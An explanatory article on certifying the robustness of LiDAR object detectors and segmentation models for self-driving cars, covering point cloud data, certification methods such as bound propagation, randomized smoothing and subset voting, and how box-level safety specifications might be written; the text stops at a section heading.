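# Certified Robustness for LiDAR Object Detection and Segmentation

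## Point clouds, certificates and LiDAR perception models

Certified robustness research tries to prove how a model behaves when its input changes. Many self-driving cars use LiDAR, a laser range sensor, to measure the street as a set of 3D points, and neural networks turn those points into a list of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Rain, dust, a loose sensor mount or a deliberate attack may shift, remove or add some of the points. A certificate would guarantee that the list stays acceptable despite such changes. Most existing guarantees cover a simpler task, in which a model names one isolated object. Guarantees are much harder to obtain for object detectors, which output a varying number of 3D boxes, and for segmentation models, which label every point in a scene.

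### What a LiDAR sweep contains

A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection yields one point with three coordinates and usually an intensity value, which depends partly on how reflective the surface is. A point cloud is the unordered set of these points, and a sweep is the point cloud from one full scan. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a public driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore with a typical LiDAR. The sensor has 32 beams, turns 20 times a second, reaches up to 70 m and measures distance to within about 2 cm.

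LiDAR sweeps contain many points, and the number depends on the hardware. In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) count 34,000 points in an average nuScenes frame, 120,000 in the older KITTI dataset and 177,000 in the Waymo Open Dataset, for which the robotaxi company Waymo used five LiDARs per car. Some points are spurious returns from things such as dust, fog or rain. Sun and colleagues found that a weak return with a stretched pulse is a strong sign of such a point.

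The points are also unevenly spread, because the beams fan out with distance. In nuScenes, a labelled object 3 m from the car contains up to 12,000 LiDAR points, while one at 80 m contains at most 100. Many objects contain far fewer, since the annotators labelled any object with at least one LiDAR or radar point. Surfaces block the laser, so the sensor records only the near side of a van and nothing of the pedestrian behind it. An average labelled frame contains 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians, surrounded by road, walls and vegetation.

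In ModelNet40, the standard test set for point cloud classifiers, each cloud comes from a computer model of a single object, such as a chair or an airplane, with no background and nothing blocking the view. Each cloud has one correct label, so a proof only has to cover that label, whereas the number of correct answers varies from one LiDAR sweep to the next.

### What a certificate is

A certificate is a proof that a model's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set, called the perturbation set. For a classifier, the property is usually that the label stays the same.

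Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, give a definition for attackers who add, delete or modify points. They measure the distance between the original cloud P and a changed cloud P′ as

d(P, P′) = max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|,

which is the smallest number of point changes that turns one into the other. The perturbation set S(P, t) contains every cloud within distance t of P. A certificate for the classifier g is then the statement that g(P′) = g(P) for every P′ in S(P, t). The attacker may put the changed points anywhere, so the set is enormous, but the number of changed points has a limit. Other work uses quite different sets. Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, consider all rotations of an object within a range of angles, for example. A certificate offers nothing outside its own set: one that covers rotations gives no protection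 against a single deleted point.

Surviving known attacks is a much weaker result than a certificate. An attack searches the perturbation set for an input that makes the model fail, and if it finds none, a better search may still succeed. Zhang and colleagues cite adaptive attacks that succeeded 100% of the time against defences based on adversarial training (training on attacked examples). Results for LiDAR detectors also depend heavily on the choice of attack. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four detectors. One attack left CenterPoint's accuracy on nuScenes cars essentially unchanged. Another, which shifts point coordinates, cut that accuracy by 65.5%, a weakness that testing with only the first attack would have missed.

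The usual summary figure is certified accuracy, the share of test cases that are both correct and covered by a certificate. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 clouds correctly and a method can certify 60 of those 90. Certified accuracy is then 60%, and no attack within the perturbation set can push accuracy on the 100 clouds below 60%. The method could not determine whether the other 30 correctly labeled clouds are robust.

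### Three families of certification methods

Bound propagation works inside the network and, as Lorenz and colleagues describe it, has three steps: enclose all the permitted inputs in a simple geometric shape, push that shape through the network layer by layer, and check that every output in the resulting shape is correct. The shape at each layer must contain every value the network could produce, but it usually contains impossible ones as well. For example, if a coordinate x lies between 1 and 2 and a layer computes x − x/2, the true result lies between 0.5 and 1. Simple interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and returns the range from 0 to 1.5. Linear bounds are more precise because they track how each value depends on the input. Imprecision still accumulates over many layers, so the method may fail to certify a network that is in fact robust. Exact methods avoid this problem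 but are practical only for small networks.

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and outputs the majority vote or some other statistic. A small shift of the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so each label's share of the vote can change only by a limited amount. If the winning label's lead is too large for that change to overturn, the output stays the same. The vote shares are estimated from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues think this is too weak for systems that classify constantly, because at an error probability of 0.001, about one certificate in 1,000 could be wrong. For a LiDAR that turns 20 times a second, with one certificate per sweep, that would be one wrong certificate every 50 seconds. More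 samples can reduce the error probability but require more computation on every input.

Voting over subsets of points also leaves the network closed. PointCert uses a hash function, a fixed rule that computes a number from each point's coordinates, to sort the points into separate sub-clouds. The base classifier labels each sub-cloud and the majority wins. An added or deleted point can change only one vote, and a modified point at most two, because it may leave one sub-cloud and enter another. If τ is the number of votes that one changed point can affect, the certificate covers

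t = ⌊lead / 2τ⌋

changed points, where the lead is the gap between the top two labels, after a small correction for ties. With 70 votes for "car", 20 for "truck" and a tie rule that favours "car", the lead is 50. The certificate then covers 25 additions or deletions, or 12 modifications. The cost is that the classifier must recognise an object from a fraction of its points, which is a serious matter when a distant car has only a few dozen to begin with. The idea has variants: *FreqCert*, a method from *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025), takes its majority vote over slices of the cloud's frequency spectrum.

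Bound propagation gives deterministic guarantees, and so does voting when a fixed rule such as PointCert's hash chooses the subsets. Randomized smoothing gives guarantees that hold with a stated confidence, as does PointGuard, an earlier voting method that draws its subsets at random. For large LiDAR models, it matters at least as much which models a method can handle and what it certifies. Bound propagation certifies the original network but needs usable bounds for every operation in it. Smoothing and voting work with almost any base model, but they certify the voting system built around it, which is slower and may be less accurate than the base model alone.

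### From a sweep to a list of boxes

Most current detectors follow a similar sequence of steps. CenterPoint is a good example because Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* lists it as the default LiDAR detector in Autoware 2.0.0, an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles.

The software first groups the points into grid cells, most of which are empty. A cell that runs the full height of the scene is called a pillar, and the smaller boxes made by also dividing the height are called voxels. Autoware's base CenterPoint model covers a square that extends 76.8 m in each direction from the vehicle. Its cells are 0.32 m wide, so the grid is 480 by 480, or 230,400 cells. Autoware Foundation's *TransFusion for Autoware (lidar_transfusion)*, the model card for another Autoware detector, lists 0.24 m pillars over a larger square. That makes about 590,000 grid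 positions, of which the network accepts at most 60,000.

Next, the detector turns the contents of each cell into a fixed-length list of numbers. *A Survey of Robust LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection Methods for Autonomous Driving* (Zimmer, Erçelik et al., 2022) describes how PointPillars, an influential early design, does this. Each point starts with three coordinates and a reflectance value. The encoder extends these four values to nine by adding the point's position relative to the centre of the cell and to the average of the points in it. A small network then condenses all the points in the cell, however many there are, into one feature vector.

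These vectors are laid out on the grid to form a bird's-eye-view feature map, an image of the scene from above with many channels instead of three colours. Convolutions combine each cell with its neighbours, so the features at each position reflect a wider patch of road. Voxel detectors usually first run 3D sparse convolutions, which compute only at or near occupied cells, and then flatten the result into a map. Many designs then merge maps of several resolutions.

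The last part of the network, the head, converts the map into boxes. CenterPoint's head produces one heatmap per class, and each local peak marks the centre of a possible object. Other outputs supply the rest of the box at each peak. Sun and colleagues write a box as seven numbers: the three coordinates of its centre, its length, width and height, and its heading angle. The detector attaches a class and a score to each box, and Autoware's base model drops boxes that score below 0.35. According to Autoware Foundation's *lidar_centerpoint* documentation, this score, which is stored in the "existence probability" field, is the network's classification confidence and not a probability.

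A detector often produces several overlapping boxes for one car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it too much. Autoware's TransFusion groups points into pillars before the exported network runs and applies the score threshold and NMS afterwards, so a proof about the network alone would not cover these steps.

### Measuring overlap and accuracy

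Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes agree by dividing the volume they share by the volume they cover together, or by taking the same ratio for areas seen from above. If a car is 4 m long and 2 m wide, and the predicted box has the right size and heading but sits 1 m too far forward, the boxes share 3 × 2 = 6 m² and together cover 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 m², so the IoU is 0.6. The Waymo benchmark requires 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, so this box would count as a miss.

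Average precision (AP) scores a detector over a whole dataset. For a given score threshold, precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A lower threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. AP condenses this trade-off into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. In the version that Sun and colleagues use,

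AP = 100 ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr,

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over object classes.

Benchmarks define a match differently. nuScenes uses the distance between box centres on the ground plane instead of overlap, and averages over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Caesar and colleagues chose this partly because a small error in the position of a pedestrian or bicycle can reduce the IoU to zero. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) adds that LiDAR data is often too sparse to estimate an object's exact extent. The misplaced car above would count as a match at the 2 m and 4 m limits. nuScenes also excludes objects with no LiDAR or radar return, so its score does not measure whether a detector finds fully hidden pedestrians.

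### Detectors in use in 2026

Chandorkar and colleagues report the following scores for their four detectors on unmodified nuScenes data. An anchor head adjusts preset boxes, a centre head looks for peaks in a heatmap, and a transformer head uses attention to weigh information from distant parts of the map.

| Detector | Grouping | Head | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Pillars | Anchor | 35.9 |
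| CenterPoint | Voxels | Centre | 58.0 |
| PillarNeSt | Pillars | Centre | 66.9 |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxels | Transformer | 70.5 |

Voxel methods remain the mainstream in research. Shang, Zhang and Ma (2026) acknowledge this in *PointLAM*, but propose a detector that keeps features for individual points instead. It reaches 68.8 mAP on the nuScenes test set, against 70.2 for the voxel-based UniMamba. Both use Mamba layers, a newer way of processing long sequences that scales better than attention. *Shape-Prior-Based Point Cloud Completion for Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes another shift, towards detectors that predict boxes directly from sparse features without building a dense map.

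Software for real vehicles changes more slowly. CenterPoint dates from 2021 and is Autoware's default, and *Lightweight 3D Object Detection via Mamba-Based Knowledge Distillation* (2026) calls its head widely adopted in autonomous driving. It is therefore a sensible first target for proofs. Commercial systems may look rather different. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data over time, so a certificate for a LiDAR-only network would cover only part of such a design.

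All of these detectors need enough points to work well. When Shang and colleagues thinned Waymo sweeps evenly, PointLAM scored 70.1 at half the original density and 25.1 at a sixteenth, on a version of mAP that also weighs heading accuracy. An attacker who chose which points to remove could lower the score at least as much, so a certificate against deletions on that scale could hardly guarantee this model a higher score.

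### Models that label every point

A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, building, vegetation or car, to each point in the sweep. *VaViT* (2026), which adapts standard image transformers to the task, reports 16 classes for nuScenes and 19 for SemanticKITTI, a labelled set of sweeps from Karlsruhe. The model's first stages resemble those of a detector. It computes features at coarser and coarser scales, carries them back to the original points, and picks the highest-scoring class for each point. Benchmarks usually report IoU for segmentation too, but count points instead of measuring volume. The IoU for a class is the number of points that both the model and the annotators assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it.

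*Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) sorts current models into four families. Point-based models such as Point Transformer V3 (PTv3) process the points directly, and projection-based models such as FRNet first flatten the sweep into a 2D image. Sparse-convolution models such as Cylinder3D work on a 3D grid, and fusion models combine several of these representations.

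Detection and segmentation can share most of a network. Autoware Foundation's *Point Transformer V3 for Autoware (ptv3)* describes a model with one encoder and two heads. One head predicts up to 500 boxes, and the other gives every point one of 15 labels, including "noise". When operators switch this model on, it also takes over ground removal for the point cloud that Autoware uses to find obstacles. By default, its filter discards points labeled as flat, drivable surface, so if the model gives a low obstacle that label, the filter could delete the points needed to detect it.

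## Why most certificates concern a single object

Certification research on point clouds began in 2021 with proofs that a classifier gives an object the same label after some of its points have changed, a much smaller problem than certifying a street scene. 3DCertify (Lorenz et al., 2021) propagates bounds through the network for objects that an attacker rotates, shears or twists. PointGuard (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) uses votes over random subsets of points to protect against added, deleted and modified points. In 2022, TPC (Chu, Li and Li) and 3DeformRS (Pérez, Pérez et al.) adapted randomized smoothing to rotations and similar changes. PointCert (Zhang et al., 2023) uses deterministic votes, and FreqCert followed in November 2025.

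| Method | Tasks | Datasets | Points per input | Perturbation set | Guarantee | Headline result on ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DCertify (2021) | Classification, part segmentation | ModelNet40, ShapeNet | 64 | Rotation within ±60° about the vertical axis | Deterministic | 95.7% of correctly classified objects |
| PointGuard (2021) | Classification | ModelNet40, ScanNet | 2,048 | Up to 30 modified points | 99.99% confidence | 69.7% certified accuracy |
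| TPC (2022) | Classification, part segmentation | ModelNet40, ShapeNet | 64 | Rotation within 10° about any axis | 99.9% confidence | 69.2% certified accuracy |
| 3DeformRS (2022) | Classification | ModelNet40, ScanObjectNN | 1,024 | Rotation within ±3° about the vertical axis | 99.9% confidence | 100% of correctly classified objects |
| PointCert (2023) | Classification | ModelNet40, ScanObjectNN | 10,000 | Up to 50 added, deleted or modified points | Deterministic | 79% certified accuracy |
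| FreqCert (2025) | Classification | ModelNet40, ScanObjectNN | 1,024 | Shifts of all points with combined size ε | Closed-form bound, but the proof has gaps | Some objects up to ε = 0.12 |

The rows are hard to compare because two of the percentages leave out objects that the classifier got wrong, and the tests used different settings. When Chu and colleagues recalculated the 3DCertify result over all test objects, it fell from 95.7% to 81.0%. Zhang and colleagues report 0% certified accuracy for PointGuard with 50 changed points, but they used subsets of 256 points so that its ordinary accuracy matched PointCert's. About 73% of subsets that size contain a changed point. Liu and colleagues obtained the 69.7% with subsets of 16 points, of which only about 21% contained a changed point.

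The FreqCert result calls for caution because its proof that small shifts leave every point in the same frequency slices relies on the inequality 2x + x² < x/2, which is false for every positive x. The proof also assumes that a slice's label cannot change if the slice keeps the same points, even though those points have moved. The FreqCert paper describes the method as the first to certify point clouds against shifts of this kind, but Chu and colleagues had reported 77.3% certified accuracy for a combined shift of 0.1 three years earlier.

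### Why classification was the tractable case

A classifier has one discrete output, so a proof has to control only one quantity. Let z_i(P′) be the score that the network gives label i on a changed cloud P′, and let y be the correct label. The label is safe across the perturbation set S if

min over P′ in S of [z_y(P′) − max_{i≠y} z_i(P′)] > 0.

The expression in brackets is the margin between the correct label and its closest rival. Even a loose lower bound on the margin certifies the label if the bound is positive. For example, if the worst-case margin is 5 and a method can only prove that it is at least 0.5, the label is certified as it would be with the exact value.

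Five of the six headline results also use PointNet, a small network from 2017. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) writes it as a single formula:

f(X) = ρ(max_{x∈X} φ(x)).

The network φ turns each point x into a list of features, using that point alone. The maximum then keeps the largest value of each feature across the whole cloud, which is the only step where points interact. A second network, ρ, turns these values into label scores. Limiting how far a point can move therefore limits how much its features can change, regardless of the other points. Deleting a point has no effect unless that point supplied the largest value of some feature.

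Lorenz and colleagues simplified even this network by leaving out PointNet's T-Nets, subnetworks that improve its accuracy, because methods based on linear bounds could not handle them efficiently. Max pooling also becomes harder to bound as point clouds grow. For rotations within ±3°, 3DCertify certified 93.5% of correctly classified objects with 64 points but only 37.1% with 1,024, even though the researchers had designed tighter bounds for the pooling step.

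More capable networks are even harder to certify. *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation* (2026) describes how PointNet++ chooses a set of widely spaced centre points, gathers the neighbours around each one and runs a small PointNet on every group. Moving the points can change the groups, so a proof would have to cover every grouping that might result.

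ModelNet40 removes further difficulties because its objects are complete. Lorenz and colleagues centred each one and scaled it to a standard size, so they did not need to certify changes of position or scale. Pérez and colleagues tested what happens when an object moves after centring. In units of the scaled object, the average shift they could certify was 0.07 for PointNet and 1.32 for CurveNet, a newer classifier trained with random shifts.

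CurveNet's average certified rotation about the vertical axis fell from about 44° on ModelNet40 to 29° on ScanObjectNN, which contains real scans where parts of an object are hidden behind other parts, although its training also differed slightly. These scans had no background, which makes them easier than street scenes.

### What changes in a street scene

An average nuScenes frame of a street scene has 34,000 points, while the six headline results use between 64 and 10,000. The number of points alone need not rule out a certificate. Lorenz and colleagues trained a PointNet specifically for certification and certified 94.9% of correctly classified 2,048-point objects against shifts of about 1% of the object's size, though the network's accuracy was only 77.4%. Chu and colleagues got better results with larger clouds because the classifier became more accurate. Their certified accuracy for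 ±3° rotations reached 90.5% at 1,024 points.

Sampling requires a lot of computation. PointGuard runs its classifier on 10,000 subsets of each point cloud by default. For a LiDAR that produces 20 sweeps a second, the same procedure would require 200,000 detector runs every second.

A detector can also go wrong in far more ways than a classifier. Even if a network shrank the 480-by-480 grid of Autoware's CenterPoint to a quarter of its width in each direction, 14,400 positions would remain, and each could produce a box. A proof would then need thousands of conditions instead of one margin, because the score at each real object must stay above the threshold and the score at each empty position must stay below it. A single loose bound at an empty position would prevent a proof that the detector reports no false objects.

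The outputs are also continuous. Unlike a label, a box can be slightly wrong, so someone has to decide how much error is acceptable. Rotation also affects the two tasks differently. If a chair turns by 3° about its own centre, its label stays the same and no point moves by more than about 5% of the object's radius. If a loose mount turns the sensor by 3°, the points from a car 50 m away shift sideways by about 2.6 m, more than the car's width. A certificate for that case must specify whether the box should follow the points or stay at the car's true position.

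The number of detected objects also varies. A detector might output 27 boxes for the original sweep and 26 or 28 for a changed one, so a proof has to match boxes to objects before it can compare them.

All the objects in a scene share one perturbation budget. PointCert's 50 changed points are 0.5% of a 10,000-point object, and 0.5% of a nuScenes sweep is 170 points. An attacker could spread 170 deletions across the street or concentrate them on one target, which would be enough to erase any labelled nuScenes object 80 m away. Separate certificates for each object would still be valid, but together they would be too pessimistic, because they would allow for an attacker who makes all 170 deletions on every object at once.

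### How many lost points a certificate can cover

The number of points on a distant object limits what any method can certify. Suppose a car returns 20 points and the perturbation set allows 20 deletions. The set then includes a sweep with no points from the car. At most, a gap remains in the road surface behind it, which could have other causes. No certificate can guarantee that a detector finds the car in that sweep. For a 1,024-point object, the same 20 deletions remove less than 2% of the points.

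In practice the limit comes much sooner. PointGuard's rule for deletions is a good way to see this. Let n be the number of points in the object, k the number in each random subset and r the number of deletions. If p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two labels, after an allowance for sampling error, the certificate holds when

p₁ − p₂ > 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. The right-hand side is the share of subsets that contain at least one of the deleted points. With 1,024 points and subsets of 16, it is about 27% for 20 deletions, so a lead of 28 percentage points is enough to cover all of them.

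With 20 points, a single deletion affects 80% of the subsets. A vote of 85% to 15% is a lead of 70 percentage points, which is too small to certify the result against even one deletion. If all 10,000 sampled subsets voted for "car", the certificate would cover three deletions. Smaller subsets would allow more deletions, but the classifier would then have to recognise a car from perhaps five points.

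PointCert has a similar problem. Only sub-clouds that contain points can vote, so 20 points produce at most 20 votes, and its formula certifies at most 10 deletions. To reach 10, each voting sub-cloud would have to contain a single point, which carries no information about an object's shape. If the method divided the car into four sub-clouds of five points each, a unanimous vote would certify at most two deletions. Liu et al. and Zhang et al. both proved that their guarantees are the largest possible without assumptions about the underlying classifier, so any improvement would have to use knowledge of the particular network.

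The limit is tighter if a detector must also resist fake cars. Suppose two sweeps are identical except that only the first contains the 20 points of the car. A third sweep, with 10 of those points, is 10 deletions away from the first and 10 additions away from the second. If one certificate guaranteed "car" after 10 deletions and another guaranteed "no car" after 10 additions, they would contradict each other on the third sweep. The deletion and addition budgets must therefore add up to less than 20.

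Deleting 20 points matters much less for an object close to the vehicle, which can return thousands, than for a distant one. A single fixed budget is therefore a poor fit for a whole street. Budgets that depend on how many points each object returns would be more informative, although they would guarantee very little for the most distant objects.

### Research habits and missing benchmarks

Most certificates may also concern single objects because researchers like to compare their results with earlier ones, which means using the same models and data. Pérez and colleagues reused 3DCertify's trained PointNet, and Chu and colleagues trained a 64-point version to match it. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) improved the bounds for pooling again, and its point cloud test used seven PointNets on ModelNet40. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning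 Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) still cites the five-year-old PointGuard as its example of certified robustness for 3D classification.

Software tools also encourage certificates for single objects. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) notes that verification tools focus mainly on classification and offer fewer examples of regression, where a network outputs continuous numbers.

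Researchers who work on LiDAR detectors often measure robustness by experiment instead of certifying it. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) tests six detectors against perturbations of increasing strength. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a 3.32-point gain in average precision for cars under simulated corruption such as extreme weather.

A shared benchmark could bring the two groups together. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verification, already provides standard file formats for networks and specifications and runs all the tools on comparable hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,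 2026) describes much the same format. To enter a LiDAR detector in a contest like this, someone would first have to write a precise specification for its boxes.

There is decent evidence that habit is part of the reason. Certification can evidently go beyond a single label, since *COMMIT* (2024) certifies systems that combine several sensors and *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies keypoint detectors, which locate particular points on an object. Lorenz and colleagues also showed that one step of 3DCertify, which bounds where a rotation can move each point, works on real point clouds of up to 300,000 points.

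But habit cannot explain the point-count limit, which applies to every method, or the fragility of some models. Lorenz and colleagues cite an attack that fooled point cloud classifiers 95% of the time with rotations of at most 2.81°, and no valid certificate can cover those rotations for an input on which the attack succeeds. CenterPoint's sharp drop under the coordinate attack suggests that LiDAR detectors have similar weaknesses.

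Researchers have therefore probably done so little work on certifying detectors largely because of habit and missing benchmarks, but these don't determine how strong the certificates could be. With a good benchmark, certifying nearby cars against small point shifts looks achievable, at least for detectors trained with certification in mind. Certifying distant cars against the deletion of many points would remain out of reach.

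## What a guarantee about 3D boxes should say

A proof about a detector needs a specification, a precise condition that defines which lists of boxes are acceptable. A poorly chosen condition can make a valid proof nearly useless, because a detector can meet it and still place a car half a metre too far away.

### Missed, misclassified and invented objects

Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, define three failures for detectors that work on camera images, and the definitions carry over to 3D boxes. Let G_i be the labelled boxes, D_j the boxes that the detector reports for a changed input x′, and τ an IoU threshold. A detector is robust to each failure if the corresponding condition holds for every x′ in the perturbation set:

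- **No missed object:** for every i there exists a j such that IoU(G_i, D_j) > τ.
- **No wrong class:** for every i there exists a j such that IoU(G_i, D_j) > τ and the classes agree.
- **No invented object:** for every j there exists an i such that IoU(G_i, D_j) > τ and the classes agree.

A useful guarantee needs conditions on both the real objects and the predicted boxes. The conditions against missed and misclassified objects apply to each real object, so extra boxes do not violate them. The condition against invented objects applies to each predicted box, so a detector that reports nothing satisfies it.

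The order of "for every" and "there exists" matters. "There exists a box that matches every object" would require a single box to match all the objects in the scene. Similarly, the conditions allow a different box to match the object for each changed input x′. It may be easier to prove that one fixed grid position detects the object for every x′, but that is a stronger requirement. Suppose a car sits on the border between two positions. As its points shift, the score at one position falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.3 while the score at the other rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The higher score never drops below 0.45, so at least one box is always above Autoware's threshold of 0.35, but neither position stays above it throughout. A successful proof for a fixed position is still valid, but the detector may be robust even if that proof fails.

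To rule out missed or misclassified objects, Elboher and colleagues also require at least as many predicted boxes as objects. This adds nothing if τ is at least 0.5 and the labelled boxes do not overlap, because a box would have to share more than half of its area with each of two objects to match both. To rule out invented objects, they require at most as many predicted boxes as objects. This catches two boxes on the same car, which would otherwise pass, but not if the detector also misses a pedestrian, because the totals then balance.

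The class condition is probably too strict for driving. Confusing a van with a truck rarely changes how the self-driving car should respond, while confusing a pedestrian with a traffic cone might. A specification could group the classes that call for the same response and require only that the predicted class is in the correct group.

### What verifiers have checked so far

Existing tools have checked these conditions only in small cases. Elboher and colleagues used images with one object and networks that output exactly one box, which let them leave out NMS. A missed object and a false detection are then the same failure. They extended each network with layers that compute the area of the intersection minus τ times the area of the union. The result is positive exactly when the IoU exceeds τ, and computing it requires no division, which most verifiers do not support.

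The networks had five or six layers and roughly 2 to 17 million parameters. They located handwritten digits, airport runways or traffic signs in images of at most 224 by 224 pixels. On 680 queries about digits, the verifier proved 183 safe, found counterexamples to 240 and left 257 undecided. Elboher and colleagues emphasise that they solved many more queries than an earlier method based on interval bounds, but only because they found counterexamples. The earlier method proved more of the digit queries safe (240).

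The results also depend heavily on the threshold. For traffic signs under the smallest perturbation in this test, the number of verified images fell from 100 at τ = 0.5 to 84 at 0.6 and 55 at 0.7. The network's boxes had an average IoU of only 0.73 on unmodified images, so many of them probably started with little or no margin above the threshold.

The current VNN-COMP includes a benchmark whose network outputs more than one box. Ladner and colleagues describe the network as a shrunken version of the image detector YOLOv2 that takes 52-by-52-pixel images and outputs five boxes at each of 169 grid positions. The property holds if at least one of these 845 boxes still predicts the object with enough confidence. It applies to the raw outputs and places no limit on the other 844 boxes, so a network could satisfy it while also predicting many objects that aren't there.

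### Why an IoU threshold is a poor safety property

An automated vehicle mainly needs to know where an object's nearest surface is, and a high IoU does not guarantee that the box locates that surface accurately. Suppose a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide is directly ahead, facing the same way as the automated vehicle. If the detector places the box 0.5 m too far away, the predicted and true boxes share 4.0 × 1.8 = 7.2 m² and together cover 9.0 m², so the IoU is 0.80. This passes the Waymo benchmark's threshold of 0.7, although the car's rear bumper is half a metre closer than the near end of the predicted box.

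Now suppose the detector gets the position right but makes the box 0.5 m too large on every side. The box measures 5.5 by 2.8 m and contains the whole car, but its IoU is only 8.1 / 15.4 = 0.53. With a certification threshold of 0.7, the dangerous box would pass and this safer one would fail. IoU also doesn't show whether a box is too close or too far away, since a box 0.5 m too close also scores 0.80.

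An IoU threshold also permits larger position errors for larger objects. At an IoU of 0.7, the box of the 4.5 m car can slide 0.79 m along its length but only 0.32 m sideways. The box of a 12 m bus can slide 2.1 m along its length. A planner that keeps a fixed distance from every box would have to make that distance large enough for the bus.

Real detections show the same weakness. In *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021) used the Waymo dataset to compare collisions computed from a detector's boxes with collisions computed from the objects' measured shapes. They enlarged the automated vehicle's box by 80% so that near misses also counted. The average IoU was 0.903 when both calculations showed a collision and 0.904 when only one did, so IoU gave practically no indication of whether the detector was right about the collision.

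Requiring the predicted box to contain the object fixes the problem with the bumper, but containment alone is too weak, because a box around the whole street would contain every car in it. A workable specification also has to limit how far the box extends beyond the object.

### Cheng's critical area and containment lemma

*Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) builds both limits into a redesign of PIXOR, a LiDAR detector that works on a bird's-eye view. The specification defines a critical area near the vehicle, where a missed or badly placed object could cause an immediate collision. The detector must find every vehicle in this area and predict each parameter of its box to within a fixed tolerance of the label. Outside the area, the detector should perform reasonably well, but no hard requirement applies.

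In Cheng's experiment, the critical area extends 30 m ahead and 15 m to each side. This cuts the number of output positions from 35,000 to 5,625, which makes a proof more manageable. The right size depends on the car's speed and braking. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 16 m to stop from 50 km/h and 64 m from 100 km/h, not counting reaction time, so 30 m would suit a city street but not a motorway.

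For each position, PIXOR outputs a detection probability and six numbers: the cosine and sine of the heading, the offset of the centre in two directions, and the logarithms of the width and length. Cheng's condition requires the probability to exceed a threshold and each of the six numbers to be within a tolerance δ of its label. This condition suits bound propagation, which produces a range for every output, because checking it only requires comparing each range with an allowed interval.

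A lemma then converts the tolerances into a safety margin. Let l and w be the predicted length and width, and let L and W be the largest true length and width that the tolerances allow. Let δ_x and δ_y be the tolerances for the centre, and κ a limit on the heading error that follows from the tolerances for sine and cosine. If all the outputs are within tolerance, the labelled box lies inside the predicted box once the latter grows by d + d_l at each end and d + d_w on each side, where

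d > √(δ_x² + δ_y²),

d_l > max over |α| ≤ κ of ½(L cos α + W sin α − l),

d_w > max over |α| ≤ κ of ½(W cos α + L sin α − w).

The proof treats displacement and rotation separately. The centre can be off by at most √(δ_x² + δ_y²), so d covers the displacement. A rectangle of length L and width W, rotated by angle α, fits inside an unrotated rectangle of length L cos α + W sin α. Half of the excess over l sticks out at each end, and d_l covers that. The same reasoning gives d_w. The factor of ½ means the guarantee holds only if each end grows by d + d_l. Cheng writes only that the length grows by this amount, which could be read as the total.

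Suppose the detector predicts a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. Each coordinate of the centre may be off by 0.1 m, and the base-10 logarithms of the length and width may be off by 0.01, which is about 2.3% of either dimension. If sine and cosine may each be off by 0.1, Cheng shows that 10° is a safe value for κ. The three margins are then about 0.14 m for d, 0.18 m for d_l and 0.41 m for d_w. The box has to grow by 0.32 m at each end and 0.55 m on each side, to 5.14 by 2.90 m.

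Most of the extra width comes from the heading, because turning a long car swings its corners sideways. If the heading limit were 2° instead of 10°, the margins would be 0.22 m at each end and 0.24 m on each side. Proving a tight bound on the heading would therefore help more than slightly tightening the bound on the centre.

These margins depend on the predicted size. Cheng also suggests fixed margins based on the largest vehicle expected, such as 6 by 2.5 m, with a monitor that checks for larger predictions while the car is driving. For that vehicle size and the 10° limit, the fixed margins would be about 0.39 m at each end and 0.68 m on each side. A planner could add them to every box as a buffer.

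The lemma is purely geometric, so a separate proof must show that a detector stays within the tolerances for every input in the perturbation set. The lemma also concerns the box at one output position. Ordinary NMS might delete that box and keep a worse one, so Cheng replaces NMS as well.

### Distances seen from the vehicle

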